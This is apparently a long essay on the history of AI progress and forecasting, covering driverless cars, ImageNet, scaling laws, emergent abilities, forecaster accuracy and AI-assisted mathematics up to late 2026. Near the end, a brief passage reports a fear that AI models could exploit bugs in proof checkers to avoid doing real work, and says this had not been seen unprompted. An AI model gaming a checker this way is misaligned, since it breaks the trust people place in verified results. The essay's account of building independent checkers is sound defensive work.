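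Even proving that a driverless car is safe enough can take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, as Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be e^(−1.09n/100,000,000). That chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive that far without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025. By then its researchers could show far fewer serious injuries than among human drivers, but on this calculation they did not yet have enough miles to show that its cars caused no more deaths.

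Game programs have rare failures too. In 2022 a team that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person, and found that KataGo misjudged certain large circular groups of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur on the team, learned to exploit this and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based opponent. Millions of games of self-play had not removed the weakness, because KataGo rarely played that way against itself. Such a weakness loses a game in Go but may kill someone on the road, so a driving program that performs as well as its makers say on an ordinary day may still be years from use.

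### Narrow skills and easy-looking ones

Mitchell argues that narrow and general intelligence do not lie on one continuum. Enthusiasts hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems". Both claims are instances of the first-step fallacy, and Mitchell thinks the obstacle people fail to expect is common sense. Brooks adds that the mistake is natural because we are used to inferring wide competence from one performance. Someone who can give you directions in a strange city can probably also explain how to pay on the bus, but a machine's success at one task does not imply such related abilities.

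Mitchell's argument holds for all the game-playing systems. Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaZero were each superb at one kind of task, and improving them further at it would not have produced a useful doctor or driver. The argument holds less well for methods. TD-Gammon's principle spread to other games and robots, and then to language models, which are much more general than Deep Blue. Her list of supposed first steps also includes GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which now looks much more like a real first step than the others do. Driverless taxis don't fit either side's view well. They do a job that many people thought would require common sense, without having much of it, partly because they can get advice from a person.

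Mitchell also discusses Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because evolution has developed them over a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a recent, thin addition that takes effort, so people misjudge which is more complicated.

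The order of events fits Moravec's paradox well. Machines won at chess 23 years before they carried paying passengers without a driver, and laundry folding was still an unmet milestone on Alexander's list in 2023. Moravec's predictions about timing were less successful. He expected machines to begin to match people's more common skills in the coming decades, as ordinary computers grew more powerful than Deep Blue. Kasparov notes that a chess program on a phone can now be stronger than Deep Blue. Better algorithms account for some of that strength, but a phone's computing power has plainly not been enough to make a robot as good with its hands as a child.

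Tesauro gave a more useful account in 1995, when he considered where to try temporal-difference learning next. A program can play backgammon against itself in simulation as often as needed, and the rules always settle which moves are legal and who has won. Robotics and financial trading have no perfect simulation and may have only limited past data. Based on these differences, one would have expected AI to master Go before driving, regardless of which people found harder. The differences can also narrow, as they did when Waymo built detailed simulators and collected millions of miles of data. This is why AI may make little progress on a task for decades and then succeed at it within a few years.

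## Image and language models whose results grew with computing power, 2012 to 2023

Recognising objects in photographs was another task on which slow progress suddenly became fast. From 2010, research groups entered programs in a yearly contest based on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs. A program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belonged to, and made an error if all five were wrong. The best error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

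Little in AlexNet's design was new. It was a many-layered descendant of the perceptron, and the method for training such networks had been widely known since 1986. The main change was scale. In *Deep Learning*, a sceptical review of the field, Marcus (2018) puts the network at 60 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training set at roughly a million pictures. The Toronto group trained it in less than a week on two graphics chips made for video games.

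### Features that worked on other pictures

In 2013 Jeff Donahue and colleagues at Berkeley tested whether a network of AlexNet's design had learned anything useful for other tasks. The network's last layer chooses among the contest's 1,000 categories, and the layer before it produces a list of 4,096 numbers describing the picture. The researchers froze the network, gave it pictures from other collections and trained only a simple classifier on these lists. With 30 training pictures per category, the classifier was right about 87% of the time on 101 kinds of object, slightly better than the best earlier method. It also beat earlier methods at telling bird species apart.

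Ross Girshick and colleagues, also at Berkeley, worked on a different task, object detection, in which a program must draw a box around each object. They had too few images with marked boxes to train a large network from scratch, so they took one trained on ImageNet and adjusted it for detection. It scored 53.7% on a standard test, against 35.1% for an earlier method that started from the same candidate boxes.

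AlexNet's success was a good early signal for computer vision in general because its first layers detected edges, colours and textures, which matter in almost any picture, whereas Deep Blue's features were specific to chess. The method also kept improving, and by 2015 deeper networks had an error rate below 4% in the contest, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised.

### Predicting the next word

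People had to label every picture AlexNet learned from, but text needs no labels if the task is to predict the next word, because the text already contains it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training automatically adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Predicting well takes knowledge: grammar helps with the word after "the keys to the cabinet", and geography helps with the word after "the capital of Peru is". But nobody knew how much of this knowledge a network would learn.

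In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever, by then all at OpenAI, trained a network only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units came to track whether a review was favourable, although the training data did not label reviews as favourable or unfavourable. A simple classifier that used the network's units correctly classified 91.8% of sentences from film reviews, against 90.2% for the previous best system. The researchers could also make the network write praise or complaints by holding that unit high or low. The gain in accuracy was small and the subject was narrow, but the result was an early hint that training only on prediction could produce abilities that researchers had not trained for.

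GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 million web pages. It could continue a passage fluently for several paragraphs. It would also attempt other tasks if a user set up the text so that the answer was the natural continuation, but it was bad at most of them. Its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and its translations into French were slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. As with the perceptron, the early results were a poor guide to the method's potential.

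GPT-3 followed in 2020 with much the same design as GPT-2 and 175 billion parameters. A user could put a few worked examples before a question, and the model would often do the task with no further training. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, it scored 44% on the MMLU exam when most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI released ChatGPT, based on a successor to GPT-3, in November 2022, less than four years after GPT-2's poor summaries.

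### How translation arrived

Machine translation had by then also moved from written rules to learning. In the late 1980s a group at IBM, which had supplied the computer for the 1954 demonstration, began work on a program that learned to translate from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. The program combined the probability that an English word corresponded to a given French one, learned from the paired texts, with the probability of a sequence of English words, learned from English alone.

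Garvin's Russian stem for "coal" or "angle" shows why this helped. Both English words correspond to the stem, so the paired texts may not show which to use. But "the magnitude of the angle" is far more common in English than "the magnitude of the coal", so the second set of probabilities would favour "angle". Nobody has to write a code for that stem or for the thousands of other ambiguous words.

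Google opened a free translation service based on such statistics in 2006. In 2016 it began to replace them with a neural network that read the whole sentence and made about 60% fewer errors in the company's own comparison. In 2017 Google researchers designed a new network for translation, the transformer. It represents each word using a weighted mixture of information from the other words, so an earlier mention of a toy box can affect how it represents "pen". The GPT models are also transformers.

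Dostert forecast three to five years, but free translation between many languages arrived more than 50 years later, through methods not based on his six rules. Those methods succeeded largely because their translations improved as researchers added data, and researchers soon learned to measure that improvement.

### Laws fitted to small models

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of a dataset, each about twice as large as the one before. In every case the error followed a power law, which means that multiplying the data by a fixed factor always multiplied the error by a fixed factor. For translation the exponent was about −0.128, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about 8.5%.

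Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues also found that the law fails when a model has so little data that it can only guess. An experiment with that little data would have given no sign that results would improve with more.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They tracked the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, and certainty gives 0. When data were plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N as follows:

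L(N) = (N_c/N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

By the formula, multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the loss by about 16%, since 10^(−0.076) is about 0.84. The loss falls from 2.38 for a model with 1 billion parameters to 1.99 for one with 10 billion, and the typical probability assigned to the correct token rises from about 9% to nearly 14%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times the parameters.

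These gains were slow but steady over a two-million-fold range of model sizes. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel with loss on the training material. Unlike Newell, Shaw and Simon in 1958, Kaplan and colleagues had a trend to extend, and a company could follow it by buying more chips and collecting more text. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as their largest model, and its loss was close to the trend.

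### What Chinchilla corrected

A company with a fixed amount of computation must choose between a larger model and more training data. Kaplan and colleagues advised using 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data when computation increases tenfold. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model.

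| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, beat it on a large range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points higher.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier advice partly to training settings that made runs on less data look worse than necessary. Kaplan and colleagues had also relied on smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to a difference in how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the table that turns tokens into numbers, which holds a large share of a small model's parameters. With 50,257 tokens and 512 numbers for each, the table has 25.7 million parameters,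 about as many as the rest of an eight-layer network.

More recent experiments suggest that finding a trend in small models depends on careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried different combinations of training settings, such as how fast the parameters change, on models with as few as 4 million parameters. They found no reliable scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations per model size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. A failure to find a trend in small models is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

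The 2020 law correctly predicted that loss would keep falling, but it was wrong about how best to use a given amount of computing power. After the correction, developers could get better models from the same computers, so anyone who had assumed the original advice couldn't be improved on would have forecast too little progress.

### A forecast made before GPT-4 was finished

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts the company made about GPT-4. The first was of the model's final loss on OpenAI's own program code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. C is the computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation was used. OpenAI made the prediction soon after the main training run began, and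 the final loss matched it closely.

The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python programming problems. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then predicted GPT-4's pass rate on each group by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. OpenAI published the results for one group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected.

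OpenAI recorded these forecasts before training ended, which makes them better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But the method works only if the small models solve a problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extend. The 15 problems OpenAI left out were the ones most likely to reveal a new ability.

Some trends would also have led to wrong predictions. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible based on the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

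### Why a smooth loss gives uneven answers

A lower loss means that correct tokens have become more probable on average, but it does not determine which questions a model will get right. For example, a small model might give the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 2% and each wrong option 1%, with the rest going to text outside the options, so it picks the correct one. If a larger model gives the correct option 4% but one of the wrong options 5%, it gets the question wrong even though the correct option has become twice as probable.

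*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how the scoring method affects the link between computing power and results on multiple-choice questions. In tests of several model families on a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the correct option's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. The correlation was that high for only 40% of the questions when the measure was the correct option's share of the probability given to all the listed options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Forecasting the score would therefore also require forecasting how much probability models give each wrong option as they grow.

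### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, while a smaller version with 13 billion parameters did so less than 10% of the time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. They listed 137 emergent abilities, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). If they were right, a model's failure on every test of a dangerous capability offers little reassurance that the next model will also lack that capability.

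In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Many of the tasks used exact match, which gives a point only if the whole answer is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting a ten-token answer completely right is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average tokens right out of ten | Exact-match score |
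|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |

On a test of 100 questions, the first two models would probably both score zero, although the second is clearly better. Counting correct tokens would show steady progress from the start. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same contrast in real results, where exact-match scores jump while the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

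The choice of measure explains many of the jumps, but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marking with two continuous measures on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. Performance still began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested whether models that differed only in their random starting points could add longer numbers than they had practised on. The models' results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure, so chance can determine whether a model of a given size has an ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure accounts for some reported jumps, while others also appear in continuous measures.

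Exact match is sometimes the measure people care about. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a ten-step plan that goes wrong at the ninth step still fails. For tasks like these, the jump in usefulness is real, but someone measuring the separate steps could have predicted it.

### Forecasting task scores from small models

Several groups have since tested how well small models predict the scores of larger ones. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no clear pattern. They also compared two studies that shared some tasks and training data, and found that a task with a clean trend in one could be irregular in the other.

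Forecasts are more accurate under controlled conditions. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) kept the model design, data mixture and ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. They predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times the computation, with an average error of 2 percentage points. They excluded results less than 5 points above guessing from the fit, so the method cannot forecast an ability that all the small models lack. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to forecast a model's scores from those of its earlier versions. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a conventional curve.

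van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to use models that score near zero. They show each model part of a worked solution, which lets even a weak one get some answers right. They vary both the amount of help and the size of the model, and fit one formula in which either of them raises the score. Setting the help to zero then gives a forecast for a large model working alone. Across three benchmarks and several families of models, the median error was 4.3 points, against 21 for a standard scaling law.

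In one test, the help came from a stronger model that had seen the solutions. Results from small models then predicted the score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation to within 3 points. This improves considerably on OpenAI's method of leaving out the hardest problems. But it requires worked solutions or a stronger model, and there may be neither for some of the abilities people most want to forecast.

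Nearly all these studies tested their predictions on existing results that the researchers had left out of the fit. AI companies also change their training data from one model to the next. This matters because models with nearly the same loss can perform substantially differently on tasks, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes.

### How forecasters did

Most AI forecasts in these years relied on people's judgement, not fitted curves. The 2016 survey of AI researchers covered 32 milestones, only some of which involved games. Alexander dated each achievement up to 2023 as well as he could.

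| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2026 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech in many accents as well as a person | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 |
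| Handle telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander judged the forecasts about right overall, with errors in both directions. As Planned Obsolescence points out, games and robotics advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, while language and programming advanced faster. Six milestones arrived before the median forecast date, each by four or five years, and five of these involved language or code.

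The organisers repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, when GPT-3 was two years old, and the answers were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the researchers expected, and none came later. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. ChatGPT appeared about three months afterwards and met five milestones that the median answers had put four to ten years away. Alexander suspects that many people based their answers on how hard a task sounded, so that a moderately hard one was five to ten years away in both 2016 and 2022. The researchers reacted to ChatGPT in the survey a year later, when the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*).

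Serious hobbyist forecasters, who sometimes compete for prize money, also struggled. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament of 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. About 70% of the forecasts were better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible range, which would score zero. The average score was 0.70, compared with the site's average of 2.17 for questions of this type.

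Prieto is cautious about the overestimates because some questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The underestimates fit other evidence. In 2021, forecasters with strong records expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022. It reached 68%, and they underestimated progress in mathematics by even more.

Forecasters also responded unevenly to new evidence. On a Metaculus question about a fairly general AI, the expected date moved from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, then drifted later. It moved sharply earlier in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a larger language model that mainly confirmed the existing trend.

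### The argument that deep learning would hit a wall

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, made the best-known sceptical case of the period. Early in 2018 he listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". His central criticism, from which most of the others follow, was that networks do well on material similar to their training examples and fail on less similar material.

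Marcus illustrated it with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks copied some even numbers they had never seen but failed on odd ones, returning 14 (1110 in binary) for 15 (1111). Every training example had ended in 0, so the networks had learned to end their answers in 0. Adding layers did not help. A person who had seen the same examples would have grasped that the rule was to copy the number.

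Marcus also had evidence from larger systems. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added irrelevant sentences to the passages of a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. If Marcus was right, a high benchmark score predicted performance only on similar material, and a larger network trained the same way would have the same failures.

Much of his list proved correct. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that GPT-4 still made up facts and made errors in reasoning. The networks remained hard to inspect and needed far more examples than people do. A person reading eight hours a day would take about 5,000 years to read as much text as GPT-3 was trained on.

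Marcus was wrong about the limits of deep learning. He thought it essentially could not handle common sense, such as whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Five years later, GPT-4 scored 95.3% on a test about everyday events and 87.5% on a set of pronoun puzzles like Winograd's sentence about the councillors. These tests measure common sense imperfectly, but anyone who used the model could see that it answered questions of this kind.

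Marcus also discussed networks that learn without labels by predicting the next frame of a film, an approach close to the one that later worked. He thought it useful but no solution to the problems he had listed. OpenAI released the first GPT model a few months later. When a model is trained on much of the web, few everyday questions are unlike anything in its training data, so scaling may have left the limit Marcus described in place while bringing most ordinary questions within it. Someone in 2018 could have accepted everything he wrote about how networks generalise and still have badly underestimated the progress of the next five years.

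## Mathematics, from school problems to open conjectures, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, results in mathematics still supported Marcus's view of neural networks. David Saxton and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks on millions of computer-generated school questions, then tested them on 40 questions from British exams for 16-year-olds. The best network got 14 right, which would have earned a pupil a grade E. It could add six ones correctly, but it also answered six when given seven ones to add. In November 2026, a mathematician working with a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

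### Word problems and contest problems

In October 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps. For example, if a baker sells 48 rolls in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, the total is 48 + 24 = 72. After extra training on such problems, GPT-3 solved about a third of them. The researchers then trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether a solution was right. They had GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest, which raised the score to about 55%. GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023, which left little room for improvement on the benchmark.

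MATH, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at Berkeley had released earlier in 2021, contains 12,500 harder problems from American high-school contests. Computer science students scored between 40% and 90% on it, and the best model scored about 7%. Larger models did only slightly better than small ones. Hendrycks and colleagues extended that trend and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. They concluded that real progress would take new methods.

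In mid-2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had helped create MATH, paid for a forecasting contest on the site Hypermind. Forecasters gave probabilities for the best MATH score each June from 2022 to 2025. Planned Obsolescence reports that they expected about 13% in June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress, and had the impression that most colleagues were even more pessimistic than he was. At the end of June 2022, Google's model Minerva scored 50%, about what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

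Minerva had 540 billion parameters, more than 10²³ times fewer than Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate. Google built it by training PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing formulas. The model wrote out its working, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts, which works because correct solutions give the same answer and wrong ones tend to give different answers. A single attempt scored only 34%. Hendrycks and colleagues had measured their trend correctly, but it applied to models without the extra training or the extra attempts. Their remark about new methods was also right, and those methods arrived little more than a year later.

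Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for July 2023, which were much more accurate. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, slightly below his central estimate. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on MATH.

### Answers that a machine can check

Progress was fast largely because computers can check much of mathematics quickly. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 5% of its attempts. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Having a person read all 100 solutions would be impractical, but a program can instantly compare each answer with the known one. Developers can then train the model to make its successful attempts more likely. If that raises the success rate to 20%, the model may begin to occasionally solve harder problems that it used to fail every time, and developers can use those solutions in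 the next round of training.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clean test of this. It trained a language model by rewarding it for correct final answers and for following a set format, and showed it no worked solutions during this stage. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, though, and many theorems have no numerical answer to check. Proof assistants deal with both problems. In Lean, the most widely used one in AI research, a proof is a piece of code, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that such proofs are hard to write because people leave out obvious steps and rely on centuries of published results, all of which must be spelled out in Lean.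 Claude put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, a task mathematicians had expected to take them years, and proved 30,300 smaller theorems on the way.

Many systems combine informal and formal reasoning. *Hilbert* describes one in which a general language model sketches an argument and a second model, trained on Lean, tries to prove it. If the second model fails, the system splits the problem into smaller goals and tries again, with Lean checking each piece.

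Reliable checking that takes little compute also let TD-Gammon and AlphaZero improve by playing themselves. Mathematics has an advantage over games, though, because the same checker works for a school exercise and a famous conjecture. Proofs of both must follow the same rules of logic, whereas the rules of backgammon can't be used to judge a move in chess.

### Olympiad medals

Geometry came first. AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The average gold medallist would have solved about 26. To make training data, a program drew random figures, deduced everything it could about them and worked back to find which points each proof needed. A language model trained on 100 million such examples learned which point or line to add when a proof was stuck. In DeepMind's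 simplest illustration, it added the midpoint of the base to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. Gelernter's machine had proved the same theorem without adding a line.

Shiven Sinha and colleagues soon tested how much of this success was due to learning. They combined an algebraic procedure from the 1970s with standard rules about angles and lengths, and solved 21 of the same 30 problems on an ordinary computer with no language model. As with the Logic Theorist's theorems, a mechanical procedure could solve much of the benchmark. However, developers could extend only the learned part of AlphaGeometry to other subjects.

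| Olympiad | System | Score out of 42 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28, one point short of gold | People translated the problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days. |
| July 2025 | Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model | 35 each, the gold standard | The models read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' two sessions of four and a half hours. |

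AlphaProof learned by attempting millions of formal problems, using a method based on AlphaZero's. A year later, general language models did better without using a formal checker during the contest. Formal systems also improved, and Harmonic's Aristotle proved five of the six 2025 problems in Lean, as Kumar (2026) notes in *Data Story · AI × Formal Verification*.

Few forecasters had expected a gold medal so soon. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Participants made forecasts alone, argued in teams and then revised their answers. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 at 2.3%, with a median date of 2035. The domain experts put it at 8.6%, with a median date of 2030.

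The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had both thought about AI progress for years, but their forecasts were only a little better. Early in 2022, Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress, put it at 16% or more.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a math test meant to last. Mathematicians wrote the problems for it and kept nearly all of them private. Each problem has an answer, such as a large number or a formula, that a program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days.

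The best models first scored below 2% on FrontierMath. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest problems, thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least". A month later, OpenAI reported about 25% for its o3 model. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a small set of still harder problems, on which the best models scored about 5%. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3% for the leader that month. Epoch AI later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, which corresponds to 40 of its 41 private problems, and OpenAI described the tier as saturated in *GPT-6 Astra*.

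Part of that rise came from corrections to the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 faulty problems among the 50 in Tier 4 and removed 7 others. Across all tiers, 42% of problems had errors, compared with Epoch AI's original estimate of 7%. Models may have received no credit for right answers to faulty problems, so the 2025 scores probably understated what the models could do and made research mathematics seem further away than it was.

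### Open problems

For some time it was unclear whether any of this would lead to new mathematics. In October 2025 OpenAI employees said that GPT-5 had solved ten of the more than a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, pointed out that the model had only found published solutions he had not known about, which was still useful as a literature search.

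The real results came quickly after that. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The conjecture is about how many pairs of points, among a given number in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Williams also reports that in September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, which is one of seven Millennium Prize problems worth a million dollars each, and that in October it released 706 significant results at once.

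The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. If true, it tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Before 2026, mathematicians could prove that at least 41.6% of these zeros were on the line. An unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2% by combining several existing lines of research, according to Anthropic. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* warned that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. The warning was reasonable, because a method that reaches 67.2% may be unable to reach 100%, but it was a poor guide to when the hypothesis would be solved.

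On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers exceeded 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

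One person reading 20 pages a day would need 34 years to read 250,000 pages, but volunteers checked the Lean version in about a day. They confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly, that the code ran without errors, and that it proved exactly that statement (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Several independent proof-checking programs then checked the proof, including two that had been formally proved unable to accept a false result. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner explains that he built one of them that year because AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people feared that a model might exploit a bug to avoid doing the real work. He had not seen a model try this without being instructed to.

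Twelve days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic published a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem. When a globe rotates, its axis stays in place, and mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace. The problem was whether every well-behaved transformation of an infinite-dimensional space (precisely, every bounded linear operator on a separable complex Hilbert space) leaves some smaller part of the space in place. Claude constructed a transformation of this kind that leaves no such part in place.

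People had announced the opposite answer at least twice. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) notes that Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo withdrew a proof in 2013 after a gap was found, and that Per Enflo posted another in 2023. An internal model found the counterexample on 14 November, nine days after reading a construction that OpenAI had used for a more modest result. Lean can't check whether the meaning of its formal statement matches the paper's, so people still have to compare the two. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) made that comparison, confirmed that the statement was about the right kind of space, and ran the proof through three checkers.

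### How late the forecasts were

The surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 included two mathematical milestones, and Alexander lists the median predicted dates. Forecasts made in 2026 erred in the same direction, including the prices in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* and the superforecasters' estimates that Williams reports.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
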